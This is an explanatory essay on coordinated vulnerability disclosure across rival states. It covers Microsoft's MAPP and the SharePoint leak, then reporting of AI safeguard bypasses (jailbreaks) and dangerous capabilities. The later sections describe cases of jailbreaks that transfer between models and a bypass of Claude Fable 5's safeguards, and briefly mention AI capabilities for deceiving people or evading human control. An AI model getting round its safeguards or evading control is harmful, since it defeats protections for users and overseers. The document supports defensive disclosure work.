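Since 2008, Microsoft has run the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which it warns security companies about vulnerabilities before releasing patches. Members sign a confidentiality agreement, may not sell attack tools, and must report after each monthly patch release on the protections they built.

The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted 19 Chinese companies among the roughly 100 members of Microsoft's vulnerability-warning program. Twelve of them also supplied CNNVD, a database that belongs to China's intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. One of the twelve, Cyber Kunlun, was finding flaws for Microsoft and receiving its warnings while it had an agreement to supply vulnerabilities to the ministry.

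Microsoft has confirmed one leak by a Chinese member. Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, announced that Microsoft had removed Hangzhou DPTech from the programme for breaching its confidentiality agreement. After Chinese groups broke into tens of thousands of organisations through Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, Microsoft reportedly investigated two more Chinese members but never named them.

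The 2025 case involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents:

- In mid-May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated the flaws at a hacking competition in Berlin.
- On 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, Microsoft notified MAPP members, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.
- On 7 July, the first known attempts to exploit the flaws began.
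- On 8 July, Microsoft released a patch.
- On 19 July, Microsoft warned customers of active attacks, and the next day it began releasing better patches.

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes attacks to two Chinese state groups and, with moderate confidence, to a third group based in China that deployed ransomware. The victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

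Nobody has publicly shown that a MAPP member leaked the flaws. According to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro suspects one did, because the first notices go out two weeks before a patch and the attacks started just before this patch came out. The timing is suggestive because an attacker who found the flaws independently would have had no obvious way to know the fix was due the next day. It's also unusual for several groups to start using the same new flaws at once.

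But MAPP members weren't the only people in China who might have known. ProPublica found that a Microsoft engineering team based in China had maintained SharePoint for years and was recently fixing bugs in the version the attackers hit. The demonstration in May could also have prompted others to examine the same part of SharePoint. And 7 July is only the earliest date on which Microsoft noticed anything.

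A leak can't explain all the damage either. heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* reports that attackers could get around one of the 8 July patches by adding a single slash to a web address. The large wave of attacks began on 17 July, by which time anyone could have studied that patch. Some victims might have been safe if the patch had worked.

### How Microsoft changed the terms

In July 2025 Microsoft cut back what it sends to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as its spokesman put it in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Instead of proof-of-concept code, they would get a general written description at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

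*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, argues that Microsoft's decision appears to confirm that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers. The decision is weak evidence of that, because Microsoft would have had good reason to take the precaution even if its investigation had found nothing, and the new limits also apply to companies that nobody has accused.

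Microsoft now runs the programme in four tiers, and the lowest gives members under a reporting duty slightly more than the terms announced in 2025:

| Tier | Notice before the monthly patch release | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, general information only | Those with a legal duty to report vulnerabilities |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New members without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members without such a duty |
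| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted members who test Microsoft's guidance |

It is disputed whether China's two-day reporting duty covers flaws in other companies' products. If it does, a member with five days' notice would have to tell the ministry well before the patch came out, while a member with 24 hours' notice wouldn't have to file until afterwards. The cut from 24 hours to six therefore mainly protects against a company that passes the information on at once, by choice or under pressure, since 24 hours is already short enough to keep compulsory filings from arriving before the patch.

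Microsoft's wording doesn't mention China. Read literally, it might now apply to European members too, since the EU began requiring reports of exploited flaws in September 2026. Microsoft presumably means a different kind of duty, though.

The limits leave ordinary users in China less protected. The maker of a Chinese antivirus product used by a hospital in Chengdu, for example, now has six hours to prepare and no sample exploit to test against. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that it was still good to have Chinese members, because they show the United States more of what China can do. He also thought Microsoft had done too little to check which of them behaved responsibly.

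Microsoft still lists Alibaba, Baidu and Cyber Kunlun as partners. It kept recipients it couldn't trust in the programme, but sent them less information and sent it later. A government could do the same with a rival.

### From one response team to another

Most countries have a national computer emergency response team, which is the obvious official channel for a warning. China's team, CNCERT/CC, has incident-response agreements with counterparts in 31 countries. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't find out which countries these are, what the agreements contain or whether they let CNCERT/CC collect vulnerability information.

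In June 2013 the White House announced that American and Russian response teams would exchange technical information about malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. Officials could also send urgent questions over the communications link that the two countries had built to reduce the risk of nuclear war. There was little time to test the arrangement, because relations collapsed the following year when Russia annexed Crimea.

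Even on paper, the arrangement covered only attacks already under way, which are much easier to share information about than unpatched flaws. A Russian official who learned what a piece of malware looked like could block it but gained little to attack with, whereas a description of an unpatched flaw would have helped with both defense and attack.

Each side finds it hard to believe that the other's response team does only incident response. CNCERT/CC shares vulnerability data with an office of the Ministry of State Security. A Chinese official could make a similar complaint about CISA, whose head sits with the director of the NSA on the board of Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. Reporting directly to the vendor avoids this problem.

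### The UN norm

Governments have agreed in principle to encourage vulnerability reporting. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted a report with norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under paragraph 13(j), states should encourage "responsible reporting of ICT [information and communications technology] vulnerabilities" and share information about available remedies.

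Under the norm, states are supposed to share remedies, which exist only after somebody has worked out what to do about a flaw. The norm doesn't specify whom a finder should tell first or how soon, and it doesn't cover flaws that a government's own agencies have found. China could argue that its 2021 rule complies because it encourages reporting, and the United States could argue that it complies even if it keeps a zero-day for years through its equities process. In 2021, a later UN expert group suggested that states consider impartial rules for handling vulnerabilities and try to curb the trade in them, but left the details to each state.

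The norm is also not binding. The 2015 report calls its norms voluntary, and the General Assembly resolution that welcomed the report only called on states to be guided by them. No UN body monitors compliance or can penalise a state that doesn't comply. Making the norm binding would take a treaty. Russia has long wanted a treaty on state conduct in cyberspace, while the United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law and the voluntary norms.

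In July 2025 the UN working group on the subject agreed to replace itself with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, whose first sessions were scheduled for 2026. The forum works by consensus, so any one state can block a stricter version of paragraph 13(j). It may help vulnerability reporting mainly by giving diplomats and technical officials from rival states a place to keep meeting. The UN also already maintains a directory of contacts whom governments can call during a cyber incident.

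### One catalogue for everybody

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, so when a vendor in Seattle warns a clinic in Shanghai about a flaw, both know they mean the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the system since 1999 with US government funding. Companies and response teams around the world, including Huawei and Alibaba, assign numbers to flaws in their own area of responsibility. China's national databases have their own numbering but usually give the CVE number as well.

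A CVE number contains almost no information that an attacker could use, which is probably why rivals have found it so easy to share. It still prevents a lot of confusion among defenders. The SharePoint flaws got four numbers, two for the original flaws and two for the ways around the first patches. Even though only one vendor and one catalogue were involved, heise online's editors admitted that after hours of discussion they couldn't form a coherent picture of which attacks used which flaws.

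On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its government contract would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and the programme has continued. A budget problem inside the US government, not an attempt to cut off a rival, had nearly stopped a service that US allies and rivals all depended on.

Several alternatives appeared within weeks. Some members of the CVE board announced a foundation that could run the programme independently of any one government. A response centre in Luxembourg launched GCVE, which lets organisations assign vulnerability numbers without a central authority. In May, ENISA opened a European vulnerability database, which a 2022 EU law had already required it to build.

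These give Europe a fallback if American funding fails, but they can't yet fully replace CVE. The European database draws heavily on CVE records and lists their numbers beside its own, so it would have much less to publish if CVE stopped. If the catalogues became fully separate, the clinic in Shanghai might get a warning under one number and a patch under another, and its staff would have to work out whether both referred to the same flaw.

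## How flaws in AI systems would be reported

A prompt that gets a clinic's chat assistant to explain how to forge a prescription has no number in the CVE catalogue, because it doesn't fit the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability. Developers can usually do something about such prompts, though, so several groups have tried to adapt CVD to them.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The developer would state the intent and scope in the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The intent could include measurable targets, such as a false-alarm rate of 0.001 for a model that detects malware. The scope would list known problems that the developer can't or won't fix in the next year, and finders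 couldn't report those.

The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model but not in another. Giving advice on forging prescriptions is a flaw if the booking company states in its card that its assistant only handles appointments. It isn't a flaw in a raw model that a developer releases for others to build on and describes as having no protections.

A finder would submit sample inputs and the outputs the model shouldn't have produced. The developer would check whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the model's card. It could also reject the report on statistical grounds, since anyone can make a good model look bad by picking its ten worst answers out of a million. In ordinary CVD, a finder whose report the vendor rejects can do little except go public. Cattell and colleagues would let the finder appeal to an independent panel, which could ask for the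 developer's test data and examine it confidentially.

Developers could write their cards so narrowly that hardly anything counted as a flaw. To guard against this, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people rely on the model for it. But they don't say how many people is enough, and at first each company would identify the common uses of its own models.

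Rival countries would probably find the panel the hardest part to share. Chinese and American developers are unlikely to show confidential test data to experts from the other country. The two countries could use the same report form without agreeing on who judges disputes.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against numbering flaws in models, except perhaps when somebody has deliberately poisoned a model's training data. A CVE number is useful if it helps people find and fix a particular weakness, and a number for a trick that works on every model wouldn't do that. Numbers are more useful for flaws in applications built around models. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 numbered vulnerabilities in products that let a model confuse a user's text with the developer's instructions, including one that the code-hosting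 company GitLab fixed in October 2026. NVIDIA's case against cataloguing flaws in models is reasonable, but somebody who finds a trick that works on several models still has to report it to the developer of each one.

### One report for several developers

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) call such flaws transferable because similar systems often share them. They summarise a proposal they wrote with 32 other people, which included a standard report, legal protection for finders, disclosure programmes at each developer and a coordination centre.

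Suppose a researcher in Lisbon hears about the prescription trick and tries it on other companies' models. It works on the American model that the booking company rents, on a French one and on a Chinese one that anybody can download. People usually call a trick like this a jailbreak or a safeguard bypass. Her report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | The three models, with their versions and how she reached each one |
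| Time | Date and hour of each test |
| Description | Safeguards against helping with prescription fraud fail |
| How to reproduce it | The exact prompts and settings |
| Policies violated | Each developer's ban on helping with fraud |
| Tags | Safeguard bypass, fraud, affects several developers |
| Frequency | Worked in 62, 48 and 71 of 100 attempts, while a plain request never worked |

Most of these fields would also suit the surname bug. The frequency field is new, and Longpre and Appel recommend it for any flaw that appears in a model's outputs.

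The researcher may have broken the developers' terms of service just by testing, since these can forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. Under the proposal, developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence she had broken their rules for researchers. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) adds that the protection should stop developers from punishing good-faith testers by closing their accounts.

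Each developer would run a disclosure programme with a form that lets people who report a flaw stay anonymous while answering questions about it. The programme would cover safety problems as well as conventional security ones. When Longpre and Appel wrote, many companies offered only an email address for reports.

She would send her report once, to a Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would pass it to the three developers and to others who could reduce the harm, such as the booking company and the site that hosts the Chinese model for download. It would also set a publication date. If the American developer had a fix in two weeks and the French one wanted another two months, the Center would have to decide how long to delay publication, as the coordinator of any multi-party embargo does.

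Some of the same people have since built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* describes an online form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, which produces a report that software can read and route. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released the form on 1 July. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, they estimate that telling a dozen organisations separately might take a finder a day or more of filling in forms. At launch, the form was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University, possible recipients include its institute that houses CERT/CC, which can then coordinate a fix among the affected vendors.

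A central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. European researchers raised the same objection to the Cyber Resilience Act. *FLARE-AI* doesn't keep such a store by default. The person who finds a flaw can create the report on their own computer and choose who gets it, although each recipient then has a copy to protect. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, none of which was a Chinese developer.

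### A bypass that reached DeepSeek

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had already coordinated a case much like the Lisbon one. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked, with almost the same wording, on services from American, French and Chinese companies. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, 50 days after the first notices.

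DeepSeek replied on 27 March. It thanked CERT/CC, called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. The note says various vendors sent statements and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement. The note also lists DeepSeek as unaffected by one of the bypasses, although it names DeepSeek among the affected services a few paragraphs earlier.

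A coordinator sponsored by CISA privately warned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that its model's safeguards could be bypassed, seven weeks before telling the public. The bypasses were of low severity on their own, and it's unclear what DeepSeek changed as a result. But the warning required no negotiation, and DeepSeek received it on the same day as three of its American competitors.

### Where a finder can send a bypass now

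OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from its policy for assigning CVE numbers, and asks finders to report them through separate channels. It generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers either, so even a conventional bug in ChatGPT may never appear in the CVE catalogue.

Those separate channels are few and restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting bypasses. Both pay for bypasses that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But a finder must first be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which in Anthropic's case covers even flaws that the company has fixed. If the Lisbon researcher had reported such a bypass to one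 of them, it wouldn't be clear that she could still tell the French and Chinese developers, who should also be told if the flaw affects their models.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude safeguard bypasses from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a bypass that worked for many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given steps for making a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies prefer not to acknowledge such reports because a record of them could help someone sue later.

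Anthropic's channel for reporting cybersecurity bypasses of its model Claude Fable 5 is much closer to CVD. Anyone can report a bypass without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only one type of harm in one model.

Competitors sometimes warn each other about flaws. In 2023 a team that included Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce some of its training data, and gave OpenAI the usual 90 days before publishing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share information about ways to bypass safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how much the members use this agreement. *FLARE-AI*'s survey of 12 reporting systems found little evidence that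 developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

In September 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *From bugs to bypasses*, on which it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre. The two agencies broadly welcomed bounties for finding ways to bypass AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to get their basic security in order first, define clearly what finders should look for and make reports easy to reproduce. They did not settle how to handle bypasses that work on more than one model, or how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use.

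Several public databases record AI flaws, but they don't replace private warnings. One of them, AVID, has been rebuilt to accept results from open-source scanning tools. In the US, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST, the federal standards agency, set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each bypass, notify all affected developers and "relevant government entities" at once, and publish statistics on how quickly developers fix them. They don't specify which governments. A Chinese developer might not want to join a system that reported its unfixed flaws to the US government, for the same reason that Western companies dislike reporting theirs to the Chinese government.

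### Whether China's databases take AI flaws

CNNVD, the vulnerability database of China's security ministry, reported a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March 2026, according to Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). Chinese officials were particularly worried about OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. China also has a National AI Security Vulnerability Database, which named its first supporting companies on 22 September 2026. The security company Venustech said it was one of them.

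Neither announcement makes clear whether the databases accept safeguard bypasses. OpenClaw is software built around a model, so its flaws may be much like the surname bug. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai keeps a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities, 53 of them published. Some entries have both CNNVD and CVE numbers, which shows that a Chinese AI company's findings can end up in both countries' catalogues. But the published examples Z.ai features are conventional bugs in software such as Linux and Apple's Safari, so they are not evidence of how it would handle a way to bypass its own model's safeguards.

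If officials treated a bypass as a vulnerability under the 2021 rule, a Chinese developer would have to report it to the industry ministry. Developers give the product's name, model and version on the ministry's platform, along with details of the flaw, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A chatbot's developer could supply all of this. The rule would also allow a researcher in Shanghai to report an unpublished bypass of ChatGPT to OpenAI, but not to a foreign coordination centre.

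DeepSeek's distinction between a jailbreak and a vulnerability would avoid these problems if Chinese regulators accepted it. OpenAI makes much the same distinction in its CVE policy.

### Testing, grading and fixing a bypass

A developer that tries the Lisbon researcher's prompt and gets a refusal can't conclude that her report is wrong. If a prompt works one time in five, five attempts in a row will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The developer may also have changed the model since her test without telling users. Longpre and Appel therefore ask for reports to state when the tester saw the flaw and how often it occurred. Cattell and colleagues propose that software also rerun the samples periodically, even after a fix, because a flaw can return in the next version of a model.

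People find it harder to agree on how serious a bypass is. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. On 12 June, after hearing of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

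Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic obviously wanted a low rating for the bypass, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could repeat the comparison.

Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale from 0 to 4. The scale rates how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could use it and how easily they could find it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. Anthropic's example is a bypass that gets a model to find the Log4j flaw. This bypass would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score 0 today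 because every scanner detects it.

A bypass's score depends on what other developers' models can do, including those in a rival country. The same prompt might score 3 on a leading American model and 0 on an older Chinese one. A high score also reveals something about how capable the model is, so a developer might be willing to send a rival the prompt but not the score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the flaws in their own models and have a reason to grade them low. They propose a published rubric, with appeals to an independent expert.

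Fixes tend to be partial, so a coordinator could not wait for a perfect one before publishing. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more innocent coding requests. If a filter missed 1% of attempts at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, though in practice the developer might close the account first. Computer Weekly reports that AISI found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

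Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle bypasses because fixing bypasses takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are enough for some methods to block a whole class of bypasses. Anthropic's filter, which took less than three weeks, supports their reply, but only for one narrow technique.

A fix for a hosted model is easier to distribute than a fix for PHP. The developer changes the model on its own servers, and every user gets the fix at once without installing anything.

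The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, can improve the next version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Longpre and Appel would have their Center notify download sites and the makers of applications, who can at least add their own filters. *FLARE-AI* leaves for future work the flaws that spread from a model to its modified versions. Someone who wants to misuse their own copy can retrain it to stop refusing, so keeping the Lisbon researcher's prompt secret mainly protects public services that run on the model, such as a clinic's assistant.

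### Why shared bypasses are most like shared bugs

A transferable bypass, meaning a way around safeguards that works on different developers' models, is probably the easiest AI finding to report across a border. A company in each country can act on it, and the finder can write to both companies without involving either government. The report also doesn't have to include evidence of the most dangerous things a model can do, whereas a capability finding consists entirely of such evidence.

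A government that keeps a bypass secret also can't be sure that no one else knows it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of bypasses in two of four leading models. Each bypass worked for many kinds of harmful request. With so many to find, though, two searchers may find different ones.

AI flaws differ from ordinary software bugs in how they are patched. When PHP's maintainers fix a flaw, they fix it for American and Chinese websites alike. AI developers each fix their own models, so the US government could have American companies block a bypass and leave it working on Chinese models. Shared exposure would then no longer be a reason to tell China.

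A state might report a jailbreak in a rival's model because criminals could use it against the state's own citizens, even if they aren't customers of the company that makes the model. Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and they can use whichever country's model is easiest to jailbreak. Hospitals in both the US and China are therefore safer if both countries' models refuse to write ransomware. This reason doesn't apply to a prompt that gets the assistant in a rival's foreign ministry to reveal documents. An intelligence agency would probably keep that prompt secret, particularly if it didn't work on its own government's assistants.

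## How dangerous capabilities would be reported, and what takes the place of a patch

When a prompt gets past a chat assistant's safeguards, the developer can try to block it. The developer can fix less when the finding is about a capability, such as evidence that a model can break into a copy of a clinic's network without help. Most of the people who can reduce that danger work elsewhere, in hospitals, software companies and government agencies.

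In June 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities and based loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). A capability finding is roughly evidence of what the proposal calls a "dual-use capability". The proposal took its definition of that term from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control.

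IAPS interviewed 66 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and changed the design as they criticised it. Many of them independently complained that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. The proposal identified four gaps in the American arrangements of the time:

- Evaluation: tests could miss dangerous capabilities, and nobody had agreed which results counted as dangerous.
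- Reporting: companies and researchers had good reasons to keep quiet.
- Coordination: no government office had the job and the staff to receive reports and pass them on.
- Defence: for some dangers, such as a model that deceives people, no agency was clearly responsible.

Some of the reasons for keeping quiet were legal. If a model worked out classified facts about nuclear weapons, its testers might commit a crime by receiving them. Testers who wanted to confirm that a model could design an illegal drug might have to make the drug.

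### From finder to defender

Suppose the testers with the copy of the clinic's network worked under this system. They could be the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator, independent researchers or a government body such as Britain's AISI. They would report to a coordinator, a new office in the US government. The report would identify the model, list the tests and their results, and describe any mitigations and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model), because a thief could use those to build a competing model.

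Those omissions could make the report harder to check. Fine-tuning is sometimes part of the elicitation method, and an agency that doesn't know how the testers got their result may fail to reproduce it.

The coordinator would sort reports by type of danger and by seriousness, perhaps using categories such as "track", "attend" and "act", which CISA already uses for software vulnerabilities. It would send each report to a working group of defenders, meaning those who can help limit the harm. CISA would lead the group on cyberattacks, and the health department would lead the group on biological weapons. Companies could join too, including those that make DNA to order. The lead agency would check the finding, and the group would plan a response. The most severe findings, such as a threat to hundreds of lives, would go to the president and the National Security Council.

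IAPS estimated that a team of 15 with a budget of $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models.

According to the proposal, the system can only work if adversaries either don't yet know that the capability exists or can't get access to a model that has it. Neither condition lasts, because people talk, and a company may release the model, have it stolen or see a competitor build an equivalent. Several of the experts also worried that capabilities might grow in steps too small for any one to cause alarm.

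### The proposal's two scenarios

In the proposal's cyber scenario, an American company discovers partway through training that its new model is much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in power grids and similar systems so the owners can patch them. A year later, an adversary of the United States builds a comparable model and attacks, with minimal effect.

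The biological scenario concerns a tool that designs viruses. Academic researchers testing it before release find that its designs are more likely to work than those of earlier versions. Forecasts suggest that many others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. A government laboratory confirms the finding. The agencies then ask the developer to restrict access, work with DNA suppliers on better ways to screen orders, and explore whether the tool could speed up vaccine development.

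The cyber scenario has an epilogue in which the attack fails. The biological scenario has none and ends with the agencies still at work. There may be no particular reason for the omission, but a convincing epilogue would have been much harder to write.

### A system for one country

IAPS designed the system for the United States, where most of the leading developers were. It left reporting systems in China and Britain, and most questions about sharing findings across borders, for later research.

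It does suggest that the US government could pass information to other governments that a capability might affect. Its examples are the Five Eyes intelligence partners, individual countries and the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. China and Russia belong to neither group. It also suggests that the US government could credibly signal that it doesn't intend to turn a capability into a weapon, an approach that would suit rivals better. As a precedent, it cites the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members are supposed to send each other yearly reports showing that their advanced biological facilities are peaceful.

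A rival might not find the signal very credible. IAPS wanted Congress to require developers to report dangerous capabilities. As under China's 2021 rule, a company would have to tell its government about a danger before anyone had a remedy. Some of the working groups would include a Defense Department agency. The proposal has no equities process for deciding whether the government may use a reported capability itself, though it suggests that agencies could sign agreements limiting how they use information from voluntary reports.

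Parts of the proposal are out of date. The original listed four possible homes for the coordinator. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* explains that a shorter version, published by the Federation of American Scientists, chose the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau was already collecting some test results under President Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some reporting duties have since come into force elsewhere. The White House clearinghouse Gold Eagle does part of the work in the cyber scenario, but it handles vulnerabilities rather than findings about models.

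The year of warning in the cyber scenario also looks optimistic now, because open-weight models have taken only months to match the leading models' autonomy in finding flaws.

### Why disclosure favours defenders in software

Four years before the IAPS proposal, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing too freely from software security. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. It released them in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI's critics also borrowed from software security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them and that secrecy didn't work.

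Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments were often right about software but might not hold elsewhere. They set out the factors that determine whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from each other. It also helps them less if they can't understand it, or if they would need a lot of money and other skills to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

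Defenders gain more from publication if they didn't already know about the problem and if many more people start working on it as a result. An effective solution must also exist and be cheap and easy to spread.

The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. What a developer publishes determines who is in the zone. A scientific insight helps strong teams that hadn't quite got there, while finished code helps weak ones. (A rival state a few months behind could well be in the zone for an elicitation method.)

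Software does well on most of these factors. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with three other cases:

- Research on how to make a dangerous virus may not lead to a defence, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. There is still no vaccine for HIV.
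- In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.
- Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs but not survive them. A centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

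Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research would often resemble these cases more than software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detecting synthetic voices with software might require listening to everybody's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

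Their account of software is a little too favourable, since few PHP servers had the October fixes a day after release. Their account of AI also needs updating, because their examples mostly involved fake text and voices. Governments now worry most immediately about AI that finds vulnerabilities. That capability threatens software, where their own argument predicts that defenders can do well. They were also writing about publication to the whole world, and a private report to a few defenders helps attackers much less unless somebody leaks it.

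Later writers have disagreed about how much of the security model to keep. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that outside researchers have made software more robust, could do the same for AI, and will continue their work even if developers ignore them. This is a good argument for letting people test models, but it doesn't settle how much testers should publish about a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding vulnerabilities help both attackers and defenders, and cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

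*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) considers whether AI agents that break into computers should fall under the life sciences' rules for research that people could misuse. The most dangerous capabilities might then need safety levels like those of biological laboratories.

### A bug and a capability finding compared

| | Software vulnerability | Capability finding |
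|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it? | The vendor | Nobody can patch it, but the developer can restrict its own model and others can prepare |
| How fast? | Days to months (71 days for PHP) | Days to restrict a model, months to decades to prepare |
| Does the fix reach everyone? | Yes, if they install it | A restriction covers only one developer's model, and preparations vary by country |
| Does the report help an attacker? | A lot, until users have patched | The bare fact helps somewhat, the elicitation method much more |
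| Can others check it without the model? | Yes, with a copy of the software | Partly, from what the model produced |
| When does it go stale? | When users have patched | When similar models are easy to get, or a new elicitation method brings out more |

Knowing only that a model has a dangerous capability is more useful to a competent laboratory than to a criminal. A criminal who learns that an unreleased model can break into hospital computer systems still has no way to do it, but a laboratory learns that the capability is achievable and may be worth paying to develop.

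Outsiders can check some capability findings better than others. A developer that claims a model can find software vulnerabilities can hand over some that the model found, and anyone with the software can confirm that they are real. The recipient still has to trust the developer that no person helped and that the model didn't take a thousand attempts. But a convincing sample of a model's help with biological weapons would be dangerous to hand over, and testing it might mean making a harmful biological agent.

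A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can also become outdated. If testers report in March that a model can't break into the clinic's network, it may succeed in June after someone gives it better tools. A software company that has patched the surname bug doesn't usually have to worry that the same bug will get worse.

### Turning one finding into many patches

A model that finds vulnerabilities can also help to solve the problem it creates. In the cyber scenario, defenders use the dangerous model to find flaws, and each flaw then goes through ordinary CVD.

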